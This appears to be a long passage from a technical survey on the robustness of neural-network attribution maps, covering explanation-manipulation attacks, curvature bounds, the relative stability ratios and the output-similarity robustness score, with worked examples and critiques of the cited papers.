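The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues required only that the predicted class stay the same, so the probabilities of the classes were free to shift. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, imposed a stricter condition and pursued a more ambitious goal. They chose a target map $\phi^t$ in advance and searched for an image $\tilde x$ that minimises

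$$\mathcal L=\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|F(\tilde x)-F(x)\|^2$$

where $F(x)$ is the list of the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second penalises any change in the outputs, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels, with softplus in place of ReLU as in the earlier attacks, and Dombrowski and colleagues tested the finished image on the original network.

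The main experiments used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and 100 random images for each of six attribution methods. The target map for each image came from a second random image. In one example, the manipulated photograph still looks like a dog and the network still classifies it as before, but its map shows the outline of a cat. Another target was a picture of a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

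The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. The loss contains no term for the size of the perturbation, so Dombrowski and colleagues compared the images afterwards and found them very similar to the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the median distance between the old and new class probabilities was on the order of 0.001. Attacks on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10 gave comparable results.

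In these results, the network's output stayed practically the same, including the probabilities of the classes it did not choose. This rules out the simplest defense of the maps, that they changed because the network's answer had begun to change. The concession by Ghorbani and colleagues still holds for the gradient, because a network can have the same output at two points but different slopes. For the manipulated photograph of the dog, the pixels to which the output is most sensitive do trace a cat.

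The defence establishes only that the gradient correctly measures the local slope, which may still be a poor account of what the network relied on to recognise a dog. Several of the six methods do not measure even that slope. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network, so its result is no longer the derivative of the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output by its own rules. Anyone who calls both maps from such a method correct must first specify what property of the network the maps measure.

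### Curvature along a surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues explained the attacks geometrically. The images for which the network gives the predicted class the same output form a surface in the space of images, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is at right angles to this surface and points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. If the surface bends sharply, a short move can turn the gradient by a large angle.

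Their theorem makes this precise. Let $n(x)=\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby points $p$ and $q$ on the surface of a softplus network,

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,q)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface near $p$, and $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the points. The number $\beta$ sets how closely the softplus function $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$ follows ReLU, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires the part of the surface near $p$ to be connected. It also requires the gradient's length to stay above a fixed minimum, because a small change to a very short gradient can change its direction greatly.

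The proof first shows that the Hessian cannot exceed $\beta$ times a constant computed from the sizes of the weight matrices. Dividing this bound by the minimum length of the gradient limits the curvature of the surface. The proof then adds up how much the gradient turns along the path from $p$ to $q$.

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=5(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ illustrates the first inequality, which holds for any smooth function. At $(0.1,\,0)$, the output is 0.05 and the gradient is $(1,0)$. The points with the same output form a circle of radius 0.1, whose curvature is $1/0.1=10$. Moving 0.05 along the circle, to about $(0.088,\,0.048)$, keeps the output at 0.05 but turns the gradient by 29 degrees, to about $(0.88,\,0.48)$. The distance between the two gradients is 0.495, just under the theorem's limit of $10\times0.05=0.5$. At $(1,0)$, where the circle of equal output has a radius of 1, the same move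 turns the gradient by only 3 degrees.

The theorem also uses distance along the surface, whereas similar inputs are usually defined by straight-line distance. A strongly folded surface can pass close to itself, so two images that are very close in a straight line may be far apart along the surface. The theorem then allows a large change in the map between two images that look the same.

As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound $\beta C\,d(p,q)$ grows without limit. The theorem therefore gives no finite guarantee for the ReLU network in the experiments, though it suggests that smoothing should help. The theorem also covers only the gradient, while the attacks succeeded against five other methods too.

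An upper limit of this kind shows that low curvature keeps the gradient steady over short distances. It doesn't prove that high curvature produced the changes in the experiments, because the gradient can change a lot on a curved surface but doesn't have to. A more direct test is to keep the attribution method fixed and change the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture in several ways and attacked its gradient maps each time. The average sensitivity was 0.61 after ordinary training, 0.21 after training on adversarially perturbed images, and 0.11 after training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The spread around these averages was wide, between 0.3 and 0.5, but the differences between them were large. Since the formula for the map was the same in all three cases, the network must account for the difference.

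The instability also depends on the attribution method. When Ghorbani and colleagues attacked several methods on the same network, Integrated Gradients was the one whose maps were the hardest to alter. The network's curvature makes large changes possible, and the method determines how much of that curvature appears in the map.

Some unstable maps are caused by a property of the network other than curvature. Transformers compute attention weights, which set how strongly each patch of an image draws on the others, and some methods use these weights as the attribution map. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that, for ordinary attention, the more concentrated these weights can become, the further an attack can shift them. Training methods that steadied gradient maps often failed to steady attention maps, and could make them less stable.

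### Equal labels and equal reasoning

A broader version of the view goes beyond the geometric argument about slopes to the network's reasoning, meaning the information it uses and the computation that leads to its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) pointed out that many tests of explanations assume a model has reasoned similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. They described the robustness requirement of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola as a direct consequence of this assumption, since an explanation that changes while the reasoning stays the same must be unfaithful. They did not defend the assumption and left its validity to later work.

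Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a changed map doesn't prove the attribution method unreliable, because the model's reasoning may really have changed. They call this mistaken inference the "third logic trap". A classifier compresses a long computation into one of a few labels, so the label reveals little about the computation. With two classes, even random reasoning would give the same label half the time. Adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a model predict the wrong class, show that a model can process two inputs very differently even when they look the same to people. An attribution attack also requires the label to stay the same, which Ju and colleagues consider a weak constraint.

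The argument from chance is strongest when there are only two classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so two unrelated computations would rarely pick the same one by luck, and in the experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues all the probabilities agreed closely. Even so, a model can reach the same outputs by different reasoning. For example, a film review may contain two phrases that are each enough for a confident negative verdict. A model could rely on one phrase in the original and the other in a slightly reworded copy, and give the same probabilities both times.

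To observe such a switch without relying on attribution methods, whose reliability was the point in dispute, Ju and colleagues built a model in two parts. An extractor reads the whole text and selects some of its words, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone, without receiving any of the extractor's internal activations. If the selected words change, the classifier has based its answer on different information.

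They trained the two parts jointly on two tasks. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The extractor selected 20 per cent of the words for SST-2 and 40 per cent for MNLI. Accuracy on SST-2 was 85.6 per cent, close to the 86.4 per cent of an ordinary classifier that Ju and colleagues trained for another experiment. Accuracy on MNLI was only about 66 per cent.

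The attack replaced up to 10 or 20 per cent of the words with words of similar meaning. It searched for replacements that changed the selected words as much as possible without changing the predicted label. Ju and colleagues counted synonyms as the same word, so replacing a selected word with its synonym did not in itself lower the overlap. With up to 10 per cent of the words replaced, the attack found a version with no overlap between the new and original selections for 31.8 per cent of the SST-2 samples. With up to 20 per cent replaced, it did so for 50.5 per cent.

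The table gives the average overlap, measured by the F1 score. For two selections of equal size, this score is the share of words they have in common. The last column gives the average overlap between two random selections, for comparison. MNLI has two rows, one for texts of the same kinds as the training data and one for texts of other kinds.

| Test data | Overlap, 10% replaced | Overlap, 20% replaced | Two random selections |
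|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| MNLI, same kinds of text | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

With 20 per cent of the words replaced, the attacked selections were about as different from the originals as random selections would be. This supports Ju and colleagues, because an observer who saw that the label was the same could infer almost nothing about which words the classifier had received. But the share of samples with no overlap is less striking than it seems. The extractor selects four words from a 20-word sentence, and two random selections of four have no words in common about 38 per cent of the time.

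Because the search is for the worst case, the percentages give the share of sentences for which an attacker could find a harmful rewording. The share of ordinary rewordings that change the selection is probably much lower. An all-or-nothing selection may also exaggerate the change. If two words have nearly equal scores, a slight shift can replace one with the other completely, whereas an ordinary classifier could keep using both.

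A more serious difficulty is that the extractor processes the whole sentence before it selects anything. Suppose it recognises a negative review from the word "tedious" but passes only a comma to the classifier, which has learned in joint training to treat a comma as a sign of a negative review. In a reworded copy, it might recognise the same word but pass only a full stop. The two selections would not overlap, although the important step, recognising "tedious", was the same both times. Ju and colleagues treat similar selections as a necessary condition for similar reasoning, which holds for the classifier but not for the model as a whole.

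Something close to this does happen in such models. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a known defect called degeneration, in which the classifier adapts to the noisy choices of a poorly trained extractor and the extractor settles on meaningless words. Zhang and colleagues attacked five models of this type on five datasets by inserting short strings of unrelated words into the text. In one beer review, inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" left the prediction correct but made the extractor select plainly wrong words. They traced the fragility to defects in the models, including degeneration and a tendency to select words that merely happen to accompany a label. Part of the effect that Ju and colleagues observed may therefore be peculiar to models with an extractor. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned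 that a claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same testing as any other explanation.

The experiment is still a useful counterexample because it shows that a reasonably accurate model can give two similar sentences the same label even when its final stage receives entirely different words from each. An unchanged label therefore does not prove that an attribution method has failed when its map changes. However, the experiment does not show that the reasoning changed in any particular attack on an ordinary classifier. When an ordinary classifier's map changes, the cause may be the network's reasoning, the attribution method, or both.

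Ju and colleagues suggested making the inference safer by testing attribution methods on models that withstand adversarial examples and by excluding predictions in which the model has little confidence. Both steps should make a change of reasoning less likely, but neither rules it out. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the maps of networks trained to withstand adversarial examples could still change when the predicted class stayed the same and the logits barely moved.

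In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) go further and treat some sensitivity as a requirement. They argue that a faithful attribution method should reveal to users when a model is fragile. Their test uses pairs of similar texts that the model labels differently. They create the pairs by replacing words with similar ones, changing letters, or changing details such as names and numbers, and they keep only the altered texts that the model classifies with more than 70 per cent confidence. A method fails if its attribution maps for the two texts remain similar.

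Manna and Sett present this as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but even that is too strong for some models. For example, a linear classifier may predict one class when $w\cdot x$ is positive and the other when it is negative. The gradient of $w\cdot x$ is $w$ everywhere, so two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary get the same map. That map is correct for both, since the model weighs every feature in the same way and only the sign of the total differs. Different labels are stronger evidence of different reasoning than matching labels are of the same reasoning, but they aren't proof.

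### The effect on users

Someone can accept all of this and still object to fragile maps, because they may mislead a user whether the fault lies in the network or in the method. Ghorbani and colleagues made this point with their example of the two tissue images, in the same paper as their concession. *eXIAA* (2025), a study of attacks on image explanations, repeats the warning for networks in use. It describes a one-step attack that needs no access to the network's architecture or weights. The attack perturbs an image using the explanation for another image, from the class to which the network gives the second-highest probability.

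The objection and the concession are compatible because Ghorbani and colleagues were describing the cause of the change in one case and its consequences in the other. A map that is correct for one image can mislead because the user takes it to apply more widely. The doctor normally sees only one map, and nothing in it shows that a slightly different scan would have produced a different one.

A steadier map would not necessarily serve the doctor better. If the network responds to different regions of two nearly identical scans, a map that always highlights the same region hides a weakness that the doctor would want to know about. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola support the robustness requirement but set no ideal value for their Lipschitz ratio, because they held that a reasonable value depends on the application and the purpose of the explanation.

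The cause of a changed explanation matters most to someone choosing an attribution method. On a sharply curved network, a method can score badly because it follows the network closely. Kiourti and colleagues make the related objection that the usual tests reveal the weaknesses of the network instead of the attribution method.

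## Measuring changes in the explanation against changes in the network

A map can change because the network responds differently, so a fair test has to take the network's response into account. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed dividing the change in the map by the change in the network's response. A large change in the map then counts heavily against the attribution method only if the network's response hardly changed.

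They objected that the local Lipschitz ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs, uses no information from inside the network and assumes that the network behaves the same way on any two similar inputs. They argued that an explanation should differ where the network's behaviour differs, because its purpose is to represent that behaviour.

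They illustrated this with a small network of 100 hidden units that separates two concentric rings of points. They scattered perturbed copies around a test point, and the network assigned them all to the same class as the original. In the hidden layer, however, some copies lay far from the original and close to points of the other class. A tester who looked only at the inputs and predicted labels would have missed this. Still, a large distance in the hidden layer does not prove that the network computed its prediction differently, because a hidden unit with no influence on the output can also change a lot.

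### Three ratios with the same numerator

The numerator is the relative change in the map:

$$\Delta_\phi(\tilde x)=\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p$$

The division goes feature by feature, so each entry is the fraction by which one score changed. The norm then combines these fractions into one number, and the calculations below use $p=2$. Relative Input Stability (RIS), Relative Representation Stability (RRS) and Relative Output Stability (ROS) differ only in the denominator:

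$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\Delta_\phi(\tilde x)}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-\tilde x}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{RRS}(x)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\Delta_\phi(\tilde x)}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{h(x)-h(\tilde x)}{h(x)}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\Delta_\phi(\tilde x)}{\max\left(\|F(x)-F(\tilde x)\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

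$h(x)$ is the internal representation, such as the activations of a hidden layer, and $F(x)$ is the vector of logits. The floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The maximum is taken over slightly perturbed copies of $x$ with the same predicted class. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable map. ROS is for testers who can see only the network's outputs. It divides by the difference in logits rather than the percentage change.

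Agarwal and colleagues measured changes in the map as percentages because attribution methods work on very different scales. If one method's scores are a hundred times larger than another's, its absolute changes will be too, even if both maps are equally stable. Percentages remove that difference, but they give the most weight to the least important features. Suppose two scores of 0.5 and 0.001 both rise by 0.01. The first has risen by 2 per cent and the second by 1,000 per cent, so the numerator depends almost entirely on a feature that a user of the map would ignore.

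The ratios also compare only the sizes of the two changes. If the hidden layer changes a lot, a map that moves to the wrong region can get the same score as one that moves to the right region. As with maximum sensitivity, a map that never changes gets the best possible score, although the argument for the ratios was that maps should vary with the network.

### The ratios for the larger of two numbers

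The network $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ outputs 1 at both $a=(1,\,0.99)$ and $b=(0.99,\,1)$. Suppose $b$ is the only perturbed copy of $a$. The Shapley values move from $(0.505,\,0.495)$ to $(0.495,\,0.505)$, so each score changes by about 2 per cent and the numerator is 0.028.

RRS requires a choice of hidden layer. For example, a network can compute the maximum of two positive numbers as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. When the input changes from $(1,\,0.99)$ to $(0.99,\,1)$, the two hidden units change from $(0.01,\,0.99)$ to $(-0.01,\,1)$ before the ReLU, so the first changes by 200 per cent.

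| Measure | Change in the denominator | Score of the Shapley map |
|---|---|---|
| RIS | 0.014 | 2.0 |
| RRS | 2.0 | 0.014 |
| ROS | 0 | $0.028/\epsilon_{\min}$ |

The ROS score depends heavily on the floor. It is 2.8 with a floor of 0.01 and about 28,000 with a floor of 0.000001. It is also very sensitive to the choice of perturbed copy. If the second number in $b$ were 1.001 instead of 1, the output would change by 0.001 and the score would be about 30 for any floor below 0.001.

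The RRS score depends on how the network computes the maximum. A network with three hidden units, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$, can compute the same function with the same Shapley values, but its score is 0.010 instead of 0.014.

For the gradient, even the numerator is undefined. The map changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so the percentage change in the second score requires dividing by zero. The floor in the formulas does not help, because it applies only to the change in the network. Zero scores are common in practice, for example when Input×Gradient explains a picture with black pixels.

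### Bounds between the measures

Agarwal and colleagues also set out to prove that the three measures limit one another. If the hidden layer is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L_1$ and the output layer with constant $L_2$, they concluded that

$$\mathrm{RIS}<\lambda_1L_1\,\mathrm{RRS},\qquad \mathrm{RRS}<\lambda_2L_2\,\mathrm{ROS}$$

A map that was steady relative to the output would then also be steady relative to the hidden layer and the input, up to these constants. The derivation starts from the Lipschitz condition $\|h(x)-h(\tilde x)\|\le L_1\|x-\tilde x\|$, takes reciprocals and multiplies both sides by the relative change in the map. It then writes each distance as the norm of the original vector times the vector's relative change, which gives $\lambda_1=\|x\|/\|h(x)\|$ and $\lambda_2=\|h(x)\|$.

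The first fraction is upside down in the paper. For a single feature with $h(x)=0.5x$, the input and the hidden unit always change by the same percentage, so RIS should equal RRS, but the printed formula would make RIS less than a quarter of RRS.

The first bound fails even with the corrected fraction, because the replacement step is exact only for single numbers. In a longer list, one entry near zero can change by a huge percentage while the list as a whole barely changes. In the two-unit network above, $L_1$ is 1.62 and $\lambda_1$ is 1.42, so the corrected bound would limit RIS to 0.033, but RIS is actually 2.0. The second bound holds, apart from complications with the floor, but it constrains little when the outputs are nearly equal, because ROS is then enormous.

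Agarwal and colleagues checked the first bound on real data and found no violations. On average, the bound was 233 per cent higher than the measured value. The lack of violations supports the inequality for the networks they tested, but the counterexample shows that it does not hold in general.

### Tests on credit, bail and income data

The tests used three datasets of personal records. In German Credit, the task is to classify 1,000 bank clients as good or bad credit risks. In COMPAS, it is to predict bail or no bail for 18,876 defendants. In Adult, it is to predict whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units on each dataset.

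They compared six attribution methods (the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, LIME and SHAP) with random scores as a control. They drew 100 test points from each dataset and made 50 perturbed copies of each, adding Gaussian noise with a setting of 0.05 to numerical entries and redrawing binary ones at random. For the neural network, they used the hidden layer before its ReLU as the internal representation.

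No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad had the best average across the datasets and the measures that take the network into account, and outperformed the others by 12.7 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the scores as logarithms and did not state whether the 12.7 per cent refers to the logarithms or the raw scores, so the practical size of the advantage is unclear. SmoothGrad averaged over noise, using the same setting, 0.05, as the perturbations. The averages for a point and its perturbed copy therefore covered much of the same region, which probably helped keep the two maps alike.

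The median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS for every method. The three denominators measure different things, so this does not mean that the maps were steadier relative to the input than to the network. An input entry close to zero can also inflate the relative change in the input, which lowers RIS.

### Small denominators in practice

In *From Movements to Metrics*, Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024) applied the three ratios to a network that recognises human actions from the positions of body joints. They moved the joints by 2.5 to 80 centimetres and compared Grad-CAM, the closely related CAM, and random maps. For "jump up", the action the network recognised best, the average ROS at 2.5 centimetres was 3.8 million for Grad-CAM and 93 million for the random maps.

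They traced these figures to very small denominators, because the network's output hardly changed. Their version of ROS divides by the percentage change in probability instead of the change in logits. This may have made the problem worse, because the probability of a confident prediction can stay close to 1 even when the logits change.

A second problem is that the score depends on the size of the perturbation. The random maps' RIS for joint positions was 1,233 at 2.5 centimetres, 620 at 5, 312 at 10 and 157 at 20. The score improved by half with each doubling because the denominator grew, although the maps were just as unrelated at every distance. Scores from studies with different perturbations are therefore not comparable, even with the same formula. Comparisons within one setting were more dependable, and Grad-CAM scored better than the random maps at every distance and on every ratio.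 But any useful method should beat random maps, and the ratios could not distinguish between Grad-CAM and CAM, which produced almost identical maps.

A demonstration for Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, shows how far these ratios can diverge from simpler measures. It applies several tests to Integrated Gradients maps of the same eight photographs:

| Measure | Average score |
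|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.00014 |
| RIS | 869,000 |
| ROS | 78 million |
| RRS, all layers | 30 |
| RRS, layers 3 to 5 | 1,682 |
| RRS, last convolutional layer | 77,205 |

The choice of layer changes RRS by a factor of more than 2,500. Agarwal and colleagues did not face that choice, because their network had only one hidden layer. The average RIS is misleading because it comes almost entirely from one photograph. For eight non-negative scores with this average, a standard deviation of 2.46 million is possible only if one photograph scored nearly seven million and the other seven scored practically zero. The software also warned that the perturbation settings had failed to change the input, so the noise may have been too small for a meaningful test of Integrated Gradients.

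Programmers must choose how to handle cases where the formulas don't work, and their choices affect the results. In Quantus, the default floor for RIS is 0.000001. Quantus also returns "not a number" if a perturbation changes the predicted class, unless the user switches that rule off.

DIDSR's *Source code for evaluator.consistency.RIS*, from a research group at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), handles both cases differently. Before dividing, it replaces any map score below 0.00001 with 0.00001, including the zero in the gradient example, whose relative change then becomes 100,000. It returns the natural logarithm of the largest ratio, so a few extreme values have less effect on an average over many images.

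If every altered copy of an image changes class, the DIDSR program returns 0. The score is a logarithm, so 0 corresponds to a ratio of 1. Because lower scores are better, an image with no valid comparison can look more stable than an image with one. DIDSR's *Source code for evaluator.consistency.consistency* also rescales values so that the smallest becomes exactly zero. When the program rescales an image this way, a change of 0.01 in the darkest pixel counts as a relative change of 1,000, while the same change in a pixel of value 0.5 counts as 0.02. The darkest pixels can then dominate the denominator and make almost any map look stable.

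### A visible change that leaves the output alone

An unchanged output makes ROS meaningless, but it can also be the starting point for a test. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, searched for a large, visible addition to an image that leaves the logits of all classes almost unchanged. They then asked whether the map ignores it. The search minimises

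$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2-\eta_1\|\delta\|_2+\mathcal R$$

The first term keeps the logits close to their original values. The second rewards a large change, since otherwise adding nothing would be the best solution. The last term, $\mathcal R$, keeps pixel values within the valid range and discourages changes outside a chosen region. Yang and Kim started the search from a picture of a dog and allowed only small adjustments, so the result still looked like a dog. In one example, the logits moved by 0.2, while the logit vector had a norm of 31.9.

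Let $g(x)$ be the average attribution in the region where the dog goes, with the map scaled to run from 0 to 1. The input independence rate is the share of correctly classified images for which

$$\frac{|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|}{g(x)}<t$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ to 10 per cent because larger changes were clearly visible in some maps. They also measure the change as a ratio, which can exaggerate changes in regions that started with little attribution. But each image counts only as a pass or a failure, so one tiny denominator cannot produce an average in the millions.

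The network was a ResNet-50 that classified scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did reasonably well. The other methods, including SmoothGrad, the most stable method in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, gave much more attribution to the region with the dog in over 80 per cent of the images. Yang and Kim called the result alarming because a user would conclude that the dog mattered to the prediction, which was the same without it. They also questioned the practice of multiplying attributions by the input, which tends to make any conspicuous object stand out.

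Some of these maps may be less wrong than they look. Suppose the network is $f=x_1+x_2-x_3$ and adding an object changes the input from $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$. The output stays at 1 because the second feature raises it as much as the third lowers it. With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients map changes from $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,1,-1)$, which correctly shows two effects that cancel out. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, which turns the second map into $(1,1,0)$ and makes the object seem to support the prediction. Their search may favour such cases, since they looked for an object whose effects add up to nearly zero. The test is therefore good evidence that positive-only maps can mislead a user, but weaker evidence that the underlying attributions are false.

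A constant map would also pass this test, so Yang and Kim added tests in which the map should change. For one of these, they pasted objects into scenes and trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, about chance, but did not reduce the second's. A good method should therefore give the object much more attribution in the first network than in the second. Grad-CAM did well on this test too, but the plain gradient differed little between the two networks. It may have stayed steady when the dog appeared partly because it changes little in general.

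### Use in 2025 and 2026

RIS, RRS and ROS are easy to run because Quantus includes them among its eight robustness tests, but several recent studies have chosen other measures. Kiourti and colleagues cite the ratios, but they use the network's output to choose which neighbouring inputs to compare instead of dividing by the change in output.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), an FDA proposal for assessing medical software, compares the maps directly, using structural similarity, the mean squared difference between pixels, and the overlap between highlighted regions. On synthetic mammograms, all three measures fluctuated noticeably when the radiation dose or the rotation of the image changed, although the network's accuracy remained stable. These measures have no denominators that can approach zero, but they bring back the problem Agarwal and colleagues wanted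 to solve, because stable accuracy across a set of images does not show that the network treated each image the same way.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes the three ratios as earlier work and studies instability from random sampling, which the ratios handle badly. When sampling makes LIME or SHAP give two different maps for the same input, the network's change is exactly zero, so all three ratios divide by the floor. Conti and colleagues instead ran each method 50 times on every input and measured how much the scores of neighbouring features in the ranking overlapped. For random forests on four tabular datasets, they counted how many top features each method kept clearly apart. SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74 to 100 per cent of the inputs, depending on the dataset.

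## Counting inputs as similar only when the network's output is close

Dividing by the change in the network's output gives very large scores when the output hardly moves. Kiourti and colleagues instead use the output to decide which inputs to compare, then measure how far apart the attribution maps of those inputs are.

They object that existing tests largely ignore differences in the output. Two images can count as similar because they look alike and share a label, even if the network's score for that label is much lower for one of them. They also object to building tests from adversarial attacks, because an attack looks for inputs on which the network behaves badly, and the test then penalises an attribution method for the network's weaknesses. They object to taking neighbours from a dataset because images that are close together in the data may not be close for the network, especially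 if it has learned the data poorly.

There is good evidence that slightly altered images often get a different output. Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions* adds noise to 32 photographs and measures the average change in their Integrated Gradients maps. The software discarded eight of the 20 photographs with printed scores because the noise had changed the predicted class. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) used stronger changes, such as rotating the image by 15 degrees or shifting it by 20 pixels. In some settings, about 99 per cent of the altered images changed class.

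However, a changed prediction does not always make a method look worse. With the check switched off, the maps of the eight discarded photographs in the Quantus demonstration moved by 0.0047 on average, and those of the other twelve by 0.0074, so discarding the eight raised the average. The distances are not adjusted for the size of the scores, so the maps of the discarded photographs may have moved less because their scores were smaller.

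### Similar inputs and the OSR score

Kiourti and colleagues count an input $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathcal N_{\rho,\delta}(x)=\{\tilde x:\ \|x-\tilde x\|\le\rho,\ |f(x)-f(\tilde x)|\le\delta\}$$

Here $f$ is the logit of the class that the network predicts for $x$. The number $\rho$ limits the change in the input, and $\delta$ limits the change in the logit. Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of $n$ such inputs:

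$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x_k)\|_2$$

Despite the name, a lower OSR means a more robust method.

The definition needs both conditions. Without the limit on the input, it would count a scene as similar to the version in which Yang and Kim added a dog without changing the logits much. The limit on the output excludes pairs of images that look the same but get very different scores.

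OSR also solves the problem of small denominators. For the network that returns the larger of two numbers, the inputs $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1)$ have the same output, so they satisfy the output condition for any $\delta$. If the second input is the only neighbour, the OSR is 0.014 for the Shapley map and 1.41 for the gradient map. Unlike Relative Output Stability, OSR does not depend on a floor, and the zero in the gradient map causes no difficulty.

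### Generating inputs with a GAN

Suitable inputs are hard to find by adding random noise, because a tester can set the size of the noise but not its effect on the logit. Kiourti and colleagues contrast noisy copies with images made by a generative adversarial network (GAN). Their generated CIFAR-10 images all have a logit within 5 of the original's, but their $\ell_\infty$ distances from the original vary. Distance is therefore a poor guide to how similarly the network scores an image.

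A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from the training images. The generator learns to make that distinction impossible. Most GANs learn from many different images, but Kiourti and colleagues train theirs on about 1,500 copies of the one image under study, so the generator learns to imitate that image. The generator's training loss also includes a term involving the logit.

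The generator passes 100 random numbers through six linear layers. The first layer has 128 neurons, and each later layer has twice as many as the one before. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels. At that rate, a test of 1,000 images would take about 13 hours of training for CIFAR-10 and 50 hours for the X-rays.

Kiourti and colleagues argue that no explicit limit on the input distance is needed, because training on copies already makes the generated images resemble the original. The procedure therefore relies on the generator's tendency to imitate instead of the $\rho$ in the definition. They note that the generated images look similar but are not always close in $\ell_2$ distance, and that image quality falls as the difference in logits grows.

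This makes it unclear which inputs the score averages over. If every training image is the same, a perfect generator would return that image whatever random numbers it received, and every method would have an OSR of zero. The variation among the generated images must come from the logit term, or from training that stops before the imitation is perfect. A longer training run could lower the OSR of every method without changing how stable the attribution maps actually are.

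The logit term has a more serious problem. As printed, it vanishes when the generated image's logit is lower than the original's by $\delta$ or more. Suppose the original has a logit of 12 and $\delta$ is 5. A generated image with a logit of 12 incurs a penalty, although it satisfies the definition perfectly, while one with a logit of 3 incurs none, although it violates the definition. The term seems to push the outputs apart instead of keeping them together. A loss that matched the definition would be

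$$\max\big(|f(\tilde x)-f(x)|-\delta,\ 0\big)$$

which is zero whenever the logits are within $\delta$ of each other. The printed formula may be a mistake, since the generated images shown in the paper do have logits within 5 of the original's. The pull towards the copies may also keep most images inside the limit, or Kiourti and colleagues may have discarded those outside it. But the details matter, because images near the edge of the permitted range could have quite different maps from images with almost the same logit.

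A simpler procedure would draw noisy copies at several noise levels and keep those that satisfy both conditions. It needs no training, and anyone can state exactly which inputs it samples. It would reject many copies if few met the output condition, but each rejected copy takes only one run of the network.

### Accurate and inaccurate networks

Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they used a well-trained network and one they deliberately trained to lower accuracy. They reasoned that a poorly trained network learns a different representation of what the inputs in each class look like. A test that takes its neighbours from the data does not account for this difference, so they expected such a test to rank the attribution methods differently on the two networks.

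They compared OSR with Bhatt and colleagues' average sensitivity measure, calculated with $\ell_\infty$ distance. The attribution methods included the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The table gives the networks' accuracy and one change in the order of the methods for each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained | Change in the sensitivity ranking |
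|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69.0% | SmoothGrad rises from second to first, ahead of the gradient |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% | Integrated Gradients rises from last to fourth |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% | Guided backpropagation falls from third to last |

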